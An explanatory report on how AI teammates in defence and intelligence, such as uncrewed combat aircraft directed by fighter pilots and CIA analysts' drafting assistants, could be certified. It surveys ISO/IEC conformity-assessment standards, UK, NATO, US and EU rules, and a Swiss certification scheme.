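# Certifying AI systems for human-machine teams in defence and security

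## AI teammates and what it means to certify one

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are building such teams for air combat, battle management and writing intelligence assessments. An AI teammate is an AI system designed to coordinate with people and adjust to them, not only to carry out single commands. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that something meets stated requirements within a stated scope, as when an aviation regulator certifies an aircraft type. As of December 2026, no authority appears to certify how well an AI system works as a teammate.

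### A fighter pilot's wingman and an analyst's assistant

The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly with crewed fighters. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave high-level tactical directives to one of these jets, a YFQ-44A made by the US company Anduril. The jet's autonomy software carried out the directives, flying manoeuvres and performing simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown beside the uncrewed jets that summer, but without controlling them. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) compares the pilot's role to a quarterback's.

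The aircraft can also fire weapons. In July 2026, a YFQ-44A launched a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. According to the US Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, but the aircraft can run the firing sequence by itself within limits the pilot sets. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force has ordered two designs into production and hopes to bring them into service around the end of the decade. It is still unclear how many of them one pilot will direct, though past proposals ranged from three to eight.

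The other team works at a desk in the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which plans to build AI "coworkers" into the software that its analysts use. The coworkers would help to draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, which are the intelligence agencies' rules for sound analysis. The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, listed these tasks in a speech and said that the software would not do the analysts' thinking for them (Government Executive, 2026). Such a coworker could plausibly be a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that can search a store of reports and write into the analyst's draft.

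Ellis expects these coworkers on all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The headline describes a different use of AI. Nobody has to coordinate with a system while it writes a report alone, so most of the questions about teaming do not arise.

### Teammate or tool

There is no agreed line between an AI tool and an AI teammate. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* quotes two definitions. Under the first, machines are teammates when they draw inferences from information, find evidence to test assumptions, debate propositions, propose solutions to unstructured problems and take part in decisions with people. Under the second, a teammate pursues the same goals as its human counterparts, can affect the current state of things, and coordinates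 its actions with theirs. Tools, by contrast, "handle inputs, not goals; require direct instruction for action; only complete assigned functions".

The two examples fit different definitions. The uncrewed aircraft fits the shorter criteria well, since the pilot gives it an objective and it works out how to fly, but it does not debate propositions with anyone. The analyst's assistant fits almost every part of the longer definition, though whether it can "affect the current state" depends on what its software permits. The same assistant can be a teammate for some tasks and a tool for others, since it is a tool under all of these definitions when it only corrects the analyst's grammar.

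Brookings' own examples show the difficulty. The article lists a US Navy system called MAGIC CARPET among existing applications of human-machine teaming. The system makes hundreds of small corrections while a pilot lands on an aircraft carrier, leaving the pilot to hold the flight path. This helps the pilot greatly, but it looks very much like completing an assigned function.

Researchers also disagree over the vocabulary. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) describe human-machine collaboration as less close than teaming, and reserve "human-autonomy teaming" for work with highly autonomous agents that have distinct roles. The defence think tank RUSI also distinguishes collaboration from teaming in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, and emphasises interdependence.

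A certifying body can ask what the person has to rely on the system to do. If the job goes wrong when the system fails to warn, adjust or behave consistently, somebody should test those behaviours, whether or not the vendor calls the system a teammate. The certifying body probably does not need to settle whether it is one.

### Model, system and team

A certificate also has to specify whether it covers the trained model, the system or the team. The system is the model together with its software, interface and equipment, and the team is the system together with its users.

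| | Uncrewed aircraft | Analyst's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained parts of the software that chooses manoeuvres | The language model |
| System | That software with the airframe, sensors, data link and cockpit controls | The language model with its standing instructions, its search of source reports and its editing screen |
| Team | The system and the F-22 pilot who directs it | The system and the analyst who answers for the assessment |

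In the aircraft programme, purchasing policy already separates software from equipment. The Air Force owns a common standard for mission software. RTX Collins writes to it for the YFQ-42, which General Atomics builds, and Shield AI does so for the YFQ-44. The aim is to run any vendor's algorithms on any compliant aircraft, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. A certificate for the software alone could in principle move with it to another airframe, but one for the whole system could not, because the new airframe handles differently and may carry other sensors.

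A good system does not guarantee a good team, because the performance of individual teammates does not extrapolate to the team, as Brookings points out. Trevithick reports that in December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned that pilots who direct these aircraft could be "drowning" in data. Testing only the aircraft would not reveal this problem, which appears when a person has to fly a fighter and supervise the aircraft at the same time.

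Testing teams is expensive, however. Machines log their own behaviour, but testers have to record by hand what the people do and then show that those people resemble the eventual users. Much of the dispute over whether to certify the team or the model alone is about whether testing teams is worth the expense.

### Certification and its neighbours

Assurance is the broader work of gathering evidence and using it to argue that a system can be relied on, whether or not this leads to a certificate. It usually produces an assurance case. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) uses the US defence definition of an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence from testing, that a system is trustworthy enough to field in a specific range of operational contexts.

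Test and evaluation supplies the evidence for certification. Suppose a test team finds that an aircraft carried out 188 of 200 directives correctly. To certify the aircraft, someone with the authority to do so must also decide that 188 is enough. That decision is hard to make at present because, as Brookings notes, no standard sets how much testing, or what kind, a human-machine team needs.

The same gap exists within the US armed forces for AI systems in general. Courtney writes that each service's test authority sets its own thresholds for sample sizes, statistical methods and adversarial trials, so approval by one carries no automatic weight with another. In his example, the Air Force has certified an AI system to monitor aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would start again and would not even have to read the Air Force's assurance case. As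 a remedy, Courtney proposes a tiered certification pathway for AI systems generally, not for teamwork specifically.

Standards bodies use "accreditation" to mean an outside body's confirmation that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. Defence writers use the term more loosely. Courtney, for example, calls the assurance case the gold standard for "AI accreditation", meaning approval of the AI system itself. He also describes a separate approval, the authority to operate, which permits software to run on a military network and routinely takes three to six months or longer to get. The analyst's assistant could be approved to run on the network and still mislead every analyst who used it.

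In a legal review of weapons, government lawyers assess whether a new weapon, or its expected use, would break international law. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to carry out these reviews. An armed uncrewed aircraft could pass such a review and still be a poor partner to its pilot. An assistant that only drafts assessments would not normally be reviewed. Some military and aviation rules already in force cover some aspects of how people and AI systems work together, but they do not provide a certificate for teaming.

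The common groundwork for such a certificate is still in draft. ISO and IEC, the international bodies that publish most technical standards of this kind, have a committee draft of *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Framework for human-machine teaming* (ISO/IEC 25589), which is meant to set out concepts and terms, technical characteristics and design principles. On 17 June 2026 they began a second project, *Artificial intelligence — Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming*. This second document would be more useful to an assessor, because it is to contain requirements that an organisation can be checked against. But it covers how an organisation puts teaming into practice, not how well a particular pilot and aircraft perform together.

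### Four properties to test

A system generalises when its performance carries over to people, tasks and conditions it did not encounter in development. It can do this without adapting. For example, an uncrewed aircraft might work equally well with fifty pilots who had no part in its training, over sea as well as desert, but treat them all alike, including one who keeps cancelling the same manoeuvre.

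Partner adaptation means that a system changes its behaviour during the work in response to a particular teammate. For example, an assistant might begin to list sources first for an analyst who always asks for them first. If it also learned to favour each analyst's preferred theory, it would be adaptive but inconsistent, because two analysts with the same evidence would get different conclusions from it.

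Communication is the exchange of what each side needs to know, in time to use it and with an honest indication of how sure the sender is. Fluency is a poor guide to its quality. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that coherent text can mask weak grounding in evidence. A system can also communicate well but generalise poorly. For example, an aircraft might lose its target whenever there is cloud, but tell its pilot immediately and plainly each time.

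Consistency means that the system treats similar cases the same way across repeated runs, different users and successive software versions. Lou and colleagues argue that when an AI system plans and acts over many steps, the "same" agent may follow a different policy from one interaction to the next, because its developers have updated the model or changed its instructions, or because it has stored memories of earlier work. A consistent system can still be wrong every time, and it can still communicate badly, as an assistant would if it always attached the same confidence level to the same evidence but never gave a reason.

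### Performance and effectiveness

Each of these properties can be measured at two levels. A measure of performance assesses whether the system's own output is accurate. For the aircraft, it might be the share of directives that the software carries out correctly, and for the assistant, the share of sentences in a summary that a reader can trace to a source. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* poses the open research question of how to verify that a language model's work meets the intelligence agencies' standards of objectivity, political independence and traceability.

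Accuracy figures depend heavily on test conditions. In an example from Brookings, an operator is told that her machine teammate is 90% accurate, but in poor visibility it may fail every time. If it always fails in poor visibility and never fails otherwise, then a tenth of the trials took place in poor visibility. In a region where visibility is poor on four days in ten, the same machine would be only 60% accurate.

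A measure of effectiveness shows whether the team does its job better with the AI system. This requires a comparison, ideally of similar crews doing the same tasks with and without the system. The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, a series of short experiments in battle management, address this kind of question. Nellis Air Force Base described the second sprint, in September 2025, as a study of how AI can help operators make faster, smarter decisions. A more recent sprint put a working crew of battle managers beside software developers for two weeks, and Henley (2026) reports that human-machine teaming can significantly speed up the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Speed is easier to measure than the quality of decisions, which requires an agreed standard of a good decision. Chen and colleagues find that research on human-machine teams still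 lacks standard benchmarks.

Measures of mission results and measures of how well the machine does its task can conflict. Brookings gives the hypothetical example of a machine that confuses two buildings and picks the wrong one for an airstrike. That building also happens to contain enemy fighters, so the mission succeeds, and an evaluator who looked only at results would miss the machine's error.

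The same assistant can make an analyst more or less accurate, depending on how the analyst uses it. Suppose an analyst working alone misjudges 8 reports in 100, and an assistant misjudges 10. If the analyst accepts everything the assistant offers, they will make 10 errors, two more than they would alone. If the analyst catches six of the assistant's mistakes and wrongly overrules it once, they will make 5.

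## What ISO standards could supply and what they leave out

ISO and IEC write standards but leave certification to separate bodies, which follow rules that ISO and IEC also publish. These rules cover certifying products, organisations and people, and they would suit an AI teammate and its users with little change. However, ISO has no finished standard for how well an AI system, or a team that includes one, has to perform.

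### Who may certify what

ISO/IEC 17065 sets the rules for bodies that certify products, processes and services. According to *Conformity assessment*, a summary by the German standards institute DIN, the standard covers these bodies' competence, consistent operation and impartiality. A certifier working under 17065 could assess the YFQ-44A with its software, data link and cockpit controls, or the analyst's assistant with its search function and editing screen. The current edition dates from 2012, and DIN (2026) took public comments on the final draft of a new one until 28 October.

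The standard applies to third parties, which are independent of both the supplier and the customer. This makes it hard to apply in defence, where the customer often does the testing. An air force that tests an aircraft it intends to buy is a second party in ISO's vocabulary, however good its testers are. A separate military airworthiness authority might be independent enough, depending on who directs and funds it.

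ISO/IEC 17024 covers the certification of persons, such as the pilot or the analyst. ISO released a new edition on 1 April 2026, according to European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards*, and certifiers have 36 months to move to it, according to the accreditation body IAS (2026). Such a certificate could show that a pilot is competent to direct uncrewed aircraft, but not that the pilot works well with a later version of the software.

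ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the certification of management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work. Under this standard, a certifier would examine how Anduril runs its AI development, but the certificate would not cover the aircraft itself.

None of these rules is specifically about teams, but ISO's definitions are broad enough to include them. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by two European standards bodies, reproduces ISO's examples of what an assessor can assess. They include products, processes, persons and organisations, "or any combination thereof", so an assessor could assess a pilot and an aircraft together.

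ISO/IEC 17067 gives guidance on designing certification schemes. The 2013 edition covers schemes for products, processes and services. The contents list of the draft second edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), shows separate annexes for schemes that certify products, management systems and persons, and another for schemes that cover several types of object at once. This edition was in ISO's final approval phase in mid-2026. A scheme for human-machine teams could use it to combine a product test, a qualification for users and a joint exercise, because a good product and qualified users do not guarantee a good team.

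CEN/CENELEC sort the whole structure into five levels:

- Level 1 contains the rules for accreditation bodies, which check that certifiers are competent.
- Level 2 concerns the activities they check, such as testing, inspection and certification.
- Level 3 contains the general rules for each activity, including 17065 and 17021-1.
- Level 4 adds rules for a particular field or scheme.
- Level 5 contains the requirements that the product, organisation or person has to meet.

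For an AI teammate, the general rules at levels 1 to 3 are in place. Work on level 4 has begun with ISO/IEC 42007, which ISO describes as a framework and guidance for developing and operating AI assessment schemes. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) lists a comment period that ended on 3 November 2026. DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, helped draft the document as a supplement to 17067 and expects it to be published in late 2027. It will help people design a scheme, but they will still need requirements for teamwork, which belong at level 5.

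Anyone who writes those requirements can use ISO/IEC 17007, which ISO/IEC (2026) revised in February, for guidance on drafting requirements and test methods that are suitable for assessment. For example, two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether an assistant "communicates clearly", but they would seldom disagree about whether it attaches a retrievable source to every key judgment.

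### What a 42001 certificate covers

The best-known AI certificate at present is awarded to organisations, under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services, and requires it to establish, maintain and keep improving an AI management system. Management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must then assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society, choose controls, and check through internal audits whether they work. The standard sets no accuracy figure or other performance level for the AI systems themselves.

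Accelleo, a British company that supplies AI to the defence sector, received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from BSI, the UK's national standards body, on 22 April 2026. BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026) describes an audit of the company's AI governance, risk management and project delivery. The certificate covers Accelleo's advisory services, its AI technologies and its computing infrastructure in the UK. These are the parts of the business that the management system covers, though a buyer could easily mistake the certificate for approval of the technologies themselves. BSI's announcement reports no trial of a product with its users.

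Suppose an intelligence agency buys an assistant from a company with the same kind of certificate. The agency has reason to believe that the company looks for risks, such as analysts trusting the assistant too much, and puts someone in charge of dealing with them. But it does not know whether its analysts will catch six out of ten of the assistant's mistakes or none. Two companies with equally good procedures could sell assistants whose mistakes are caught at very different rates. James Hannam, Accelleo's head of information security, says in the announcement that assurance in defence cannot rely on a single standard.

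ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements to 17021-1 for bodies that audit organisations against 42001. According to ISO/IEC (2025), its 2025 edition covers the competence of audit teams, how much time an audit should take, later surveillance audits, and the suspension or withdrawal of a certificate. It also includes a template for the certificate. These rules make it harder for a certifier to sell a quick audit by people who know little about AI.

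Quinn, in *UK Sets Global Benchmark With New ISO For AI Auditors*, reports that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and that many of them also develop AI, which raises doubts about their independence. In September 2025, UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, had seven certifiers, including BSI's certification arm, close to accreditation for ISO 42001 audits and 12 more in progress. Accreditation makes an audit more trustworthy, but the audit still assesses the organisation rather than its AI systems.

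Management-system certificates can still be useful for AI teammates, and medical devices provide a strong argument for them. CEN/CENELEC report that, under the EU's earlier medical device rules, certifiers expected makers of software devices to accept an assessment of their full quality system, because nobody can test software exhaustively. The present rules no longer require this, yet CEN/CENELEC know of no maker of software devices that has chosen a route based only on examining and checking the product. The same reasoning applies to an aircraft that might meet thousands of combinations of weather, targets and pilots. A test team can try only some of them, so it matters how the company finds and fixes the faults that the trials missed.

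The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches for some high-risk systems. An outside assessor examines both the provider's quality system and the technical documentation of the particular AI system. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the assessor, it must run its own. CEN/CENELEC identify 17065, the standard for product certifiers, as the preferred basis for third-party assessment of these systems. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a defence authority could copy this arrangement but is not bound by it.

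### Standards for the AI system itself

ISO and IEC have a growing set of documents about AI systems as products. International Standards and Technical Specifications (TS) can contain requirements, which an assessor can check, while Technical Reports (TR) contain only information. A certification scheme can still use guidance, but its owner has to rewrite "should" as "shall" and decide what counts as meeting each requirement.

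The most general of these documents is ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems. A quality model is a structured list of the characteristics that make a product good. The 2023 edition takes an older list for software and adds characteristics specific to AI:

- Functional adaptability is how well a system learns from data or from the results of its earlier actions and uses this in later predictions.
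- Robustness is how well it stays correct as circumstances change.
- User controllability is how well a user can intervene in its operation in time.

The model also covers "quality in use", which concerns the results that particular users get in a particular setting. This is the closest the document comes to assessing a team. But the model doesn't specify how much of each characteristic is enough. A companion document, TS 25058, gives guidance on evaluating a system against the model. ISO's list of AI standards shows both under revision in mid-2026. The replacement for TS 25058 will have "measurement" in its title, which suggests more help with metrics, but the project had only just been registered.

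TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems, is more specific. It covers whether a person can observe the system's state, how control passes between person and machine, how much time and resources the transfer takes, and how the system reacts to uncertainty during the transfer. BSI's *ART/1*, the work list of the UK's AI standards committee, dates the British publication of TS 8200 to April 2024. Suppose an F-22 pilot cancels an attack run and takes over the routing of the uncrewed aircraft. With TS 8200, an assessor could ask whether the pilot can see what the aircraft is doing, how many seconds the handover takes, and what the aircraft does if the pilot is too busy to respond. These questions are useful for a teaming scheme, but an aircraft could do well on all of them and still be a poor teammate because the pilot has to take over ten times in every sortie.

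ISO/IEC 42105 extends TS 8200 to human oversight, which it describes as human control and monitoring of AI systems. It applies to all types of organisation and every stage of a system's life. It had reached its final draft in mid-2026. Because it provides guidance rather than requirements, a certifier could not simply test a product against it. A European draft on the same subject, described in CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is to include requirements as well as guidance. That draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

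The 42119 series covers testing. Part 2, an overview of how to test AI systems, appeared in 2025. Part 3, on verification and validation, was in draft in mid-2026, and work had started on a part about red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Part 8 will cover the quality of generative systems that take a text prompt and return text, as the analyst's assistant does. Testing the assistant's quality should reveal any sources it invents, but would not measure whether the analyst notices them. No part of the series on ISO's list has a title about testing people and AI systems together.

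ISO and IEC are collecting examples of human-machine teamwork in TR 42109, *Use cases of human-machine teaming*, which was a committee draft in mid-2026. As a Technical Report, it will not contain requirements, but it could help a scheme owner choose realistic tasks for a trial. It may also show which kinds of team the committee had in mind when it drafted the teaming framework.

Another, older Technical Report, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), comes from ISO's work on ergonomics, the study of how people interact with equipment and systems. It covers robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems, with separate sections on the effects of one such system on a person, the interaction between them, and the effects of several systems interacting with each other. The last of these is relevant to a pilot who may have to direct several uncrewed aircraft at once.

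European defence specialists have begun to select from these documents. The annex of standards in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) has 56 entries, including 25059, TS 25058, TS 8200, 42001, 42006 and 42105. It omits the draft framework for teaming and the collection of use cases, although it includes other documents at an equally early stage.

The table below lists the ISO document that would help most with each of the four properties from the previous section, and with traceability. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how a decision was reached, and which software version and people were involved. The table introduces three documents: TS 6254, on explaining the output of AI systems; TS 25570, on assessing their reliability; and ISO/IEC 24970, on logging. The gaps are a judgement based on the documents' published scopes and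 titles.

| Property | Document that helps most | What it could supply | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | TS 42119-2 (2025), with robustness as described in 25059 | A common approach to planning tests, and a name for what they measure | How many unfamiliar users and tasks to include, and how different they must be from those in development |
| Partner adaptation | 25059 (2023) | The idea of functional adaptability | A test of whether the system adjusts to one particular teammate, and how quickly |
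| Communication | TS 6254 (2025) | Aims and methods for explaining a system's output | Whether the right message arrives in time, whether the person understands it, and whether the system understands the reply |
| Consistency | TS 25058 (2024); TS 25570 was a working draft in mid-2026 | Guidance on evaluating quality, and later on reliability | Limits on how far behaviour may vary between runs, users and software versions |
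| Traceability | 24970, a final draft in mid-2026 | A common basis for logging what the AI system did | What the person saw, decided and had the authority to decide |

The gap on variation between runs is easier to fill than the one on partner adaptation. An authority could set a limit on variation by testing the software alone, but testing adaptation requires an agreed set of teammates to adapt to, and the aircraft and the assistant would need different sets.

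### From a legal aim to a test result

Getting from a broad aim, such as "the system must be robust", to a numerical test result requires several decisions. The Swiss CertAInty project illustrates these decisions. Researchers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences worked with CertX, a Swiss certification company, to develop a certification scheme, drawing on 38 regulations, standards and guidance documents, including ISO/IEC standards and guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency.

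In *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, Denzel, Brunner and colleagues demonstrate the scheme on software that classifies photographs of skin lesions, including cancers. They start with robustness, one of the aims of the EU's AI Act, and derive the objective that the applicant must verify the trained model throughout its operating context and document the results. They then specify the "means of compliance", or what the applicant must do to meet that objective, which here is to test the model on ideal images, on images with disturbances that could occur in practice, and on images with several disturbances at once.

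The researchers chose two disturbances, electronic noise from the camera and changes in brightness, and set a realistic range for each. They ran 1,000 simulations on every test image at each level of disturbance. They measured accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval, and used two measures of how well the model's stated confidence matched how often it was right. One of these was the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

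With a slight change in brightness, the model was right 72.6% of the time on average, plus or minus 7 percentage points. With the stronger levels of noise and brightness combined, the average was 67.5%, plus or minus 35 points, and the calibration error rose from 0.09 to 0.21. The wider interval and poorer calibration are much more worrying than the loss of about five points in average accuracy, because performance became less predictable and the model's confidence became a worse guide to it. An assessor who looked only at average accuracy might miss both problems. The wider interval also extends above 100%, which is impossible for accuracy, so a certifier should ask for a better method of calculating it.

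The scheme requires the applicant to set a goal for accuracy, and Denzel and colleagues explain that an assessor can compare the results with it. They give no goal for the skin-lesion software, so the example does not end in a pass or a fail. Someone with medical knowledge would have to decide whether 67.5% is acceptable.

The same steps would work for a team. The right-hand column of this table is an illustration with invented numbers and is not part of the Swiss scheme.

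| Step | Skin-lesion software | Analyst's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The system is robust | Analysts can oversee the assistant and overrule it |
| Objective | Verify the model throughout its operating context | Verify that analysts notice when a drafted judgment lacks support |
| Means of compliance | Test on ideal, disturbed and doubly disturbed images | Give drafts to analysts who had no part in development, with unsupported judgments in some of them |
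| Metric | Accuracy with its confidence interval, and calibration error | Share of unsupported judgments that analysts reject, and share of sound ones that they wrongly reject |
| Evidence | 67.5% accuracy under the stronger combined disturbance | Analysts reject 162 of 200 unsupported judgments and 9 of 200 sound ones |
| Decision | Needs a goal for accuracy | Needs a limit for each kind of error |

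The second metric in the assistant's column is necessary because an analyst who rejected everything would get a perfect score on the first.

*AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a later version of the Swiss scheme in which 62 of the 139 objectives concern human oversight, more than any other subject. But these objectives have only 65 means of compliance between them, while the 36 objectives for reliability have 105. The paper also identifies 95 technical methods for assessing AI models, and the subjects it lists for them include transparency, reliability and security but not human oversight. Much of the evidence on oversight would therefore probably have to come from documents and descriptions of procedures.

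The skin-lesion example has a similar weakness. To make the software transparent to physicians, Denzel and colleagues produce maps that show which parts of an image influenced the result. They consider the maps fairly intuitive even for lay people but do not report a trial in which physicians used them. A physician might find a map easy to read and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

Trials with people are also harder to repeat. A computer can add noise to the same photograph a thousand times, and the earlier attempts will not affect how the model handles the later ones. An analyst who has found one planted error will look harder for the next, so every further trial needs new drafts or new analysts.

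## What defence and aviation authorities already require

Several authorities already decide whether an AI system may enter military service or fly, and some of their rules cover the people who use it. The American operational test comes closest to testing a whole human-machine team, because typical service members use the equipment under realistic conditions.

| Regime | Who decides | On what evidence | Are people tested together with the machine? |
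|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The owner of the risk, with senior officials or ministers for higher risks | Tests and risk assessments in proportion to the risk | Users must take part in testing, but each project sets its own pass mark |
| NATO | Member states for their own systems, NATO bodies for theirs | Self-assessment against six principles, and existing certification procedures | No common rule |
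| United States | Senior Pentagon officials for autonomous weapons, acquisition officials for most other systems | Developmental and operational tests | Yes, in operational tests of major programmes |
| European Defence Agency | Nobody, since it only advises member states | A proposed list of properties and test phases | Recommended |
| EU civil aviation | The aviation safety regulator | Analysis and tests by the manufacturer | Often, for cockpit equipment |

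### The United Kingdom: confidence in proportion to reliance

*JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is part of the UK Ministry of Defence's internal rules. Staff must apply it from a system's early research to its disposal, and AI from outside suppliers must meet the same requirements. It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images, command-and-control algorithms, and tools that propose courses of action. It excludes common office tools if their output carries little risk. A British version of the analyst's assistant would probably be covered, because a wrong key judgment could mislead a minister.

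The central rule is that confidence in a system "must be commensurate with the reliance placed upon it". An assistant that drafts key judgments therefore needs much more evidence than one that corrects grammar. The ministry provides no scale of dependability, so the risk owner has to judge whether the evidence is adequate. Two risk owners could reasonably ask for different amounts of testing for the same assistant.

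Project teams rate the risk of each use of AI by how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The rating determines how senior the approver must be. A risky project may have to go to the ministry's investment committee or to ministers, even if it would normally fall below their threshold. Weapons and "novel and contentious" uses get special scrutiny.

The rating uses residual risk, the risk that remains if all the controls work as intended. This is a weak point for human-machine teams, because the main control is often a person. Suppose the assistant misjudges 10 reports in 100, and the project team assumes that analysts will catch nine of the mistakes. The residual risk then looks small, and a fairly junior official might approve the assistant. If the analysts catch only four, six mistakes get through. A trial with analysts would reveal this, but the rule on risk ratings does not require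 one.

Most of the other evidence comes from testing the AI system in its operating context. The project must set performance targets and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Tests must include realistic edge cases, and the system must behave safely when inputs come from outside its operating context. The ministry requires separate data for training, testing and verification, and intends a separate team to use the verification data.

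Where AI replaces older technology or a human decision, the project may argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. In JSP 936's example of route planning, the risk of failure should be no greater than when a person planned the route. This comparison is harder to make for an AI teammate. The uncrewed aircraft gives the fighter pilot a second job rather than replacing the pilot, and that job has no equivalent in the old way of flying.

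Programmes should use civil standards where possible and consult military standards for the "military delta", the extra demands of military use. If the ministry buys a robotic system from the civil sector, it must identify how the military operating context differs and test how far performance drops. For example, a delivery drone tested with reliable satellite navigation would need new tests with jamming. The same approach would work for ISO's guidance on controllability. An assessor could start with its questions about how control passes from aircraft to pilot, then add the case in which an enemy has cut the data link.

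### British rules for human/AI teams

JSP 936 has a chapter on "human/AI teams" that includes several compulsory rules. Projects must involve users in developing and testing the system, including tests of software updates and retrained models. Users include operators, maintainers and people whom the system affects. Projects must also write requirements for human factors, with acceptance criteria, and analyse which functions belong to people and which to the AI system. This analysis is partly meant to show that people remain accountable for the system's effects.

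A British project must therefore test its system with users, but it sets its own pass criteria. One project might require analysts to reject four out of five unsupported judgments, while another might only require them to say the display is clear. The ministry notes that its general human factors process and the related defence standard do not specifically address AI, so projects get little help in choosing these criteria.

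Under the ministry's rules, training should cover a wide variety of scenarios, including edge cases that put the team under stress and make it fall back on other ways of working. Users also need to learn how the system behaves and what its limits are, so that they can adjust their trust to the conditions. This describes appropriate reliance well, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, but the ministry sets no measure of whether training has achieved it.

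The strictest rule in JSP 936 applies when people and AI train together and learn from each other's behaviour, in which case the project must provide assurance of each team's overall behaviour, case by case. This is as close as JSP 936 comes to certifying a team, and it could be very expensive. An air force with 40 pilots, each training with a separate copy of software that learns, would need 40 assessments, and presumably another whenever a pilot moved to a different copy. The air force could save money by freezing the software before training began, but the aircraft would then be less able to adapt to its pilot.

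Other rules matter more for the analyst's assistant. The ministry warns that believable but wrong output from a language model may lead people into poor decisions. Documents must state clearly if AI helped to produce them. If an AI system gives advice, the project should identify other sources of the same information, to show how much the AI influences the person's decision. For important or risky decisions, an expert should make additional checks on the output. An agency could follow all these rules and still not know how often its analysts notice a mistake, although the expert's checks would provide useful data on this.

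### Who oversees the British rules

Each part of the UK Ministry of Defence has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have done so, including the three armed services, the defence laboratory and the nuclear weapons establishment. The officers submit annual statements of ethical assurance, which must be based on evidence that an auditor could check.

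These officers make sure that somebody has the job of assessing each AI system and that serious concerns reach senior people. They do not develop, test or certify the systems themselves. A statement from the Royal Air Force's officer would therefore be evidence about how the service manages AI, not about any particular aircraft.

The ministry says its implementation of responsible AI is at a "formative stage". The biggest challenge across all the officers' statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. The ministry also acknowledges it is still turning its general policy into guidance for particular uses. Both problems are serious because the rule relies so heavily on judgement. Without a scale for measuring dependability, a risk owner needs expert advice that may not be available.

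Intelligence agencies that buy AI also have to rely on suppliers for much of the evidence needed to assess it. *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, from the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, CETaS, proposes a "system card" that government and supplier would complete together. The card has sections on law, the supply chain, performance, security and ethics, with room for the results of red teaming and robustness tests. Contract clauses would oblige the supplier to share information. The agency would decide who is accountable for the purchase, assess the completed card before deployment and keep checking the system afterwards.

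No section of the card is specifically about how analysts work with the system, so a supplier could probably complete the card without watching an analyst use the product. An agency could fairly easily add a section for user trials, but it would have to run most of the trials itself, since few suppliers have access to working intelligence analysts. The institute acknowledges that its method takes considerable expertise and organisational capacity, and that suppliers may be reluctant to share everything.

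### NATO's unfinished certification standard

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI on 7 February 2023. Each member state nominates one person to the board. NATO (2023) said the standard would be complete by the end of that year and would turn the alliance's AI principles into "concrete checks and balances". The principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation.

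NATO does not appear to have issued the standard. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a presentation from NATO headquarters, listed the alliance's main policies on new technology in May 2024, but not the standard. That November, the British ministry wrote that the board was still developing it. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, records the start of the work in its timeline but no publication. A restricted version may exist, but it would be of little use to a company that wants to show a buyer that its product complies.

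Even a finished standard would probably not cover teaming performance. In its plan for the board, NATO describes a "process standard" that, like ISO/IEC 42001, would concern how people develop and manage AI. NATO's own bodies would have to comply once the board issued it, but member states could choose whether to use it. Under the same plan, the leaders of NATO's AI projects periodically assess their own work against the principles.

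NATO relies on existing procedures to test particular systems. Its 2021 principles provide for testing throughout a system's life, including through NATO or national certification procedures. The principle of governability also calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An assessor could easily test whether a pilot can switch off an aircraft's autonomy, but testing whether the interaction is "appropriate" would be much harder because NATO has published no criterion for it.

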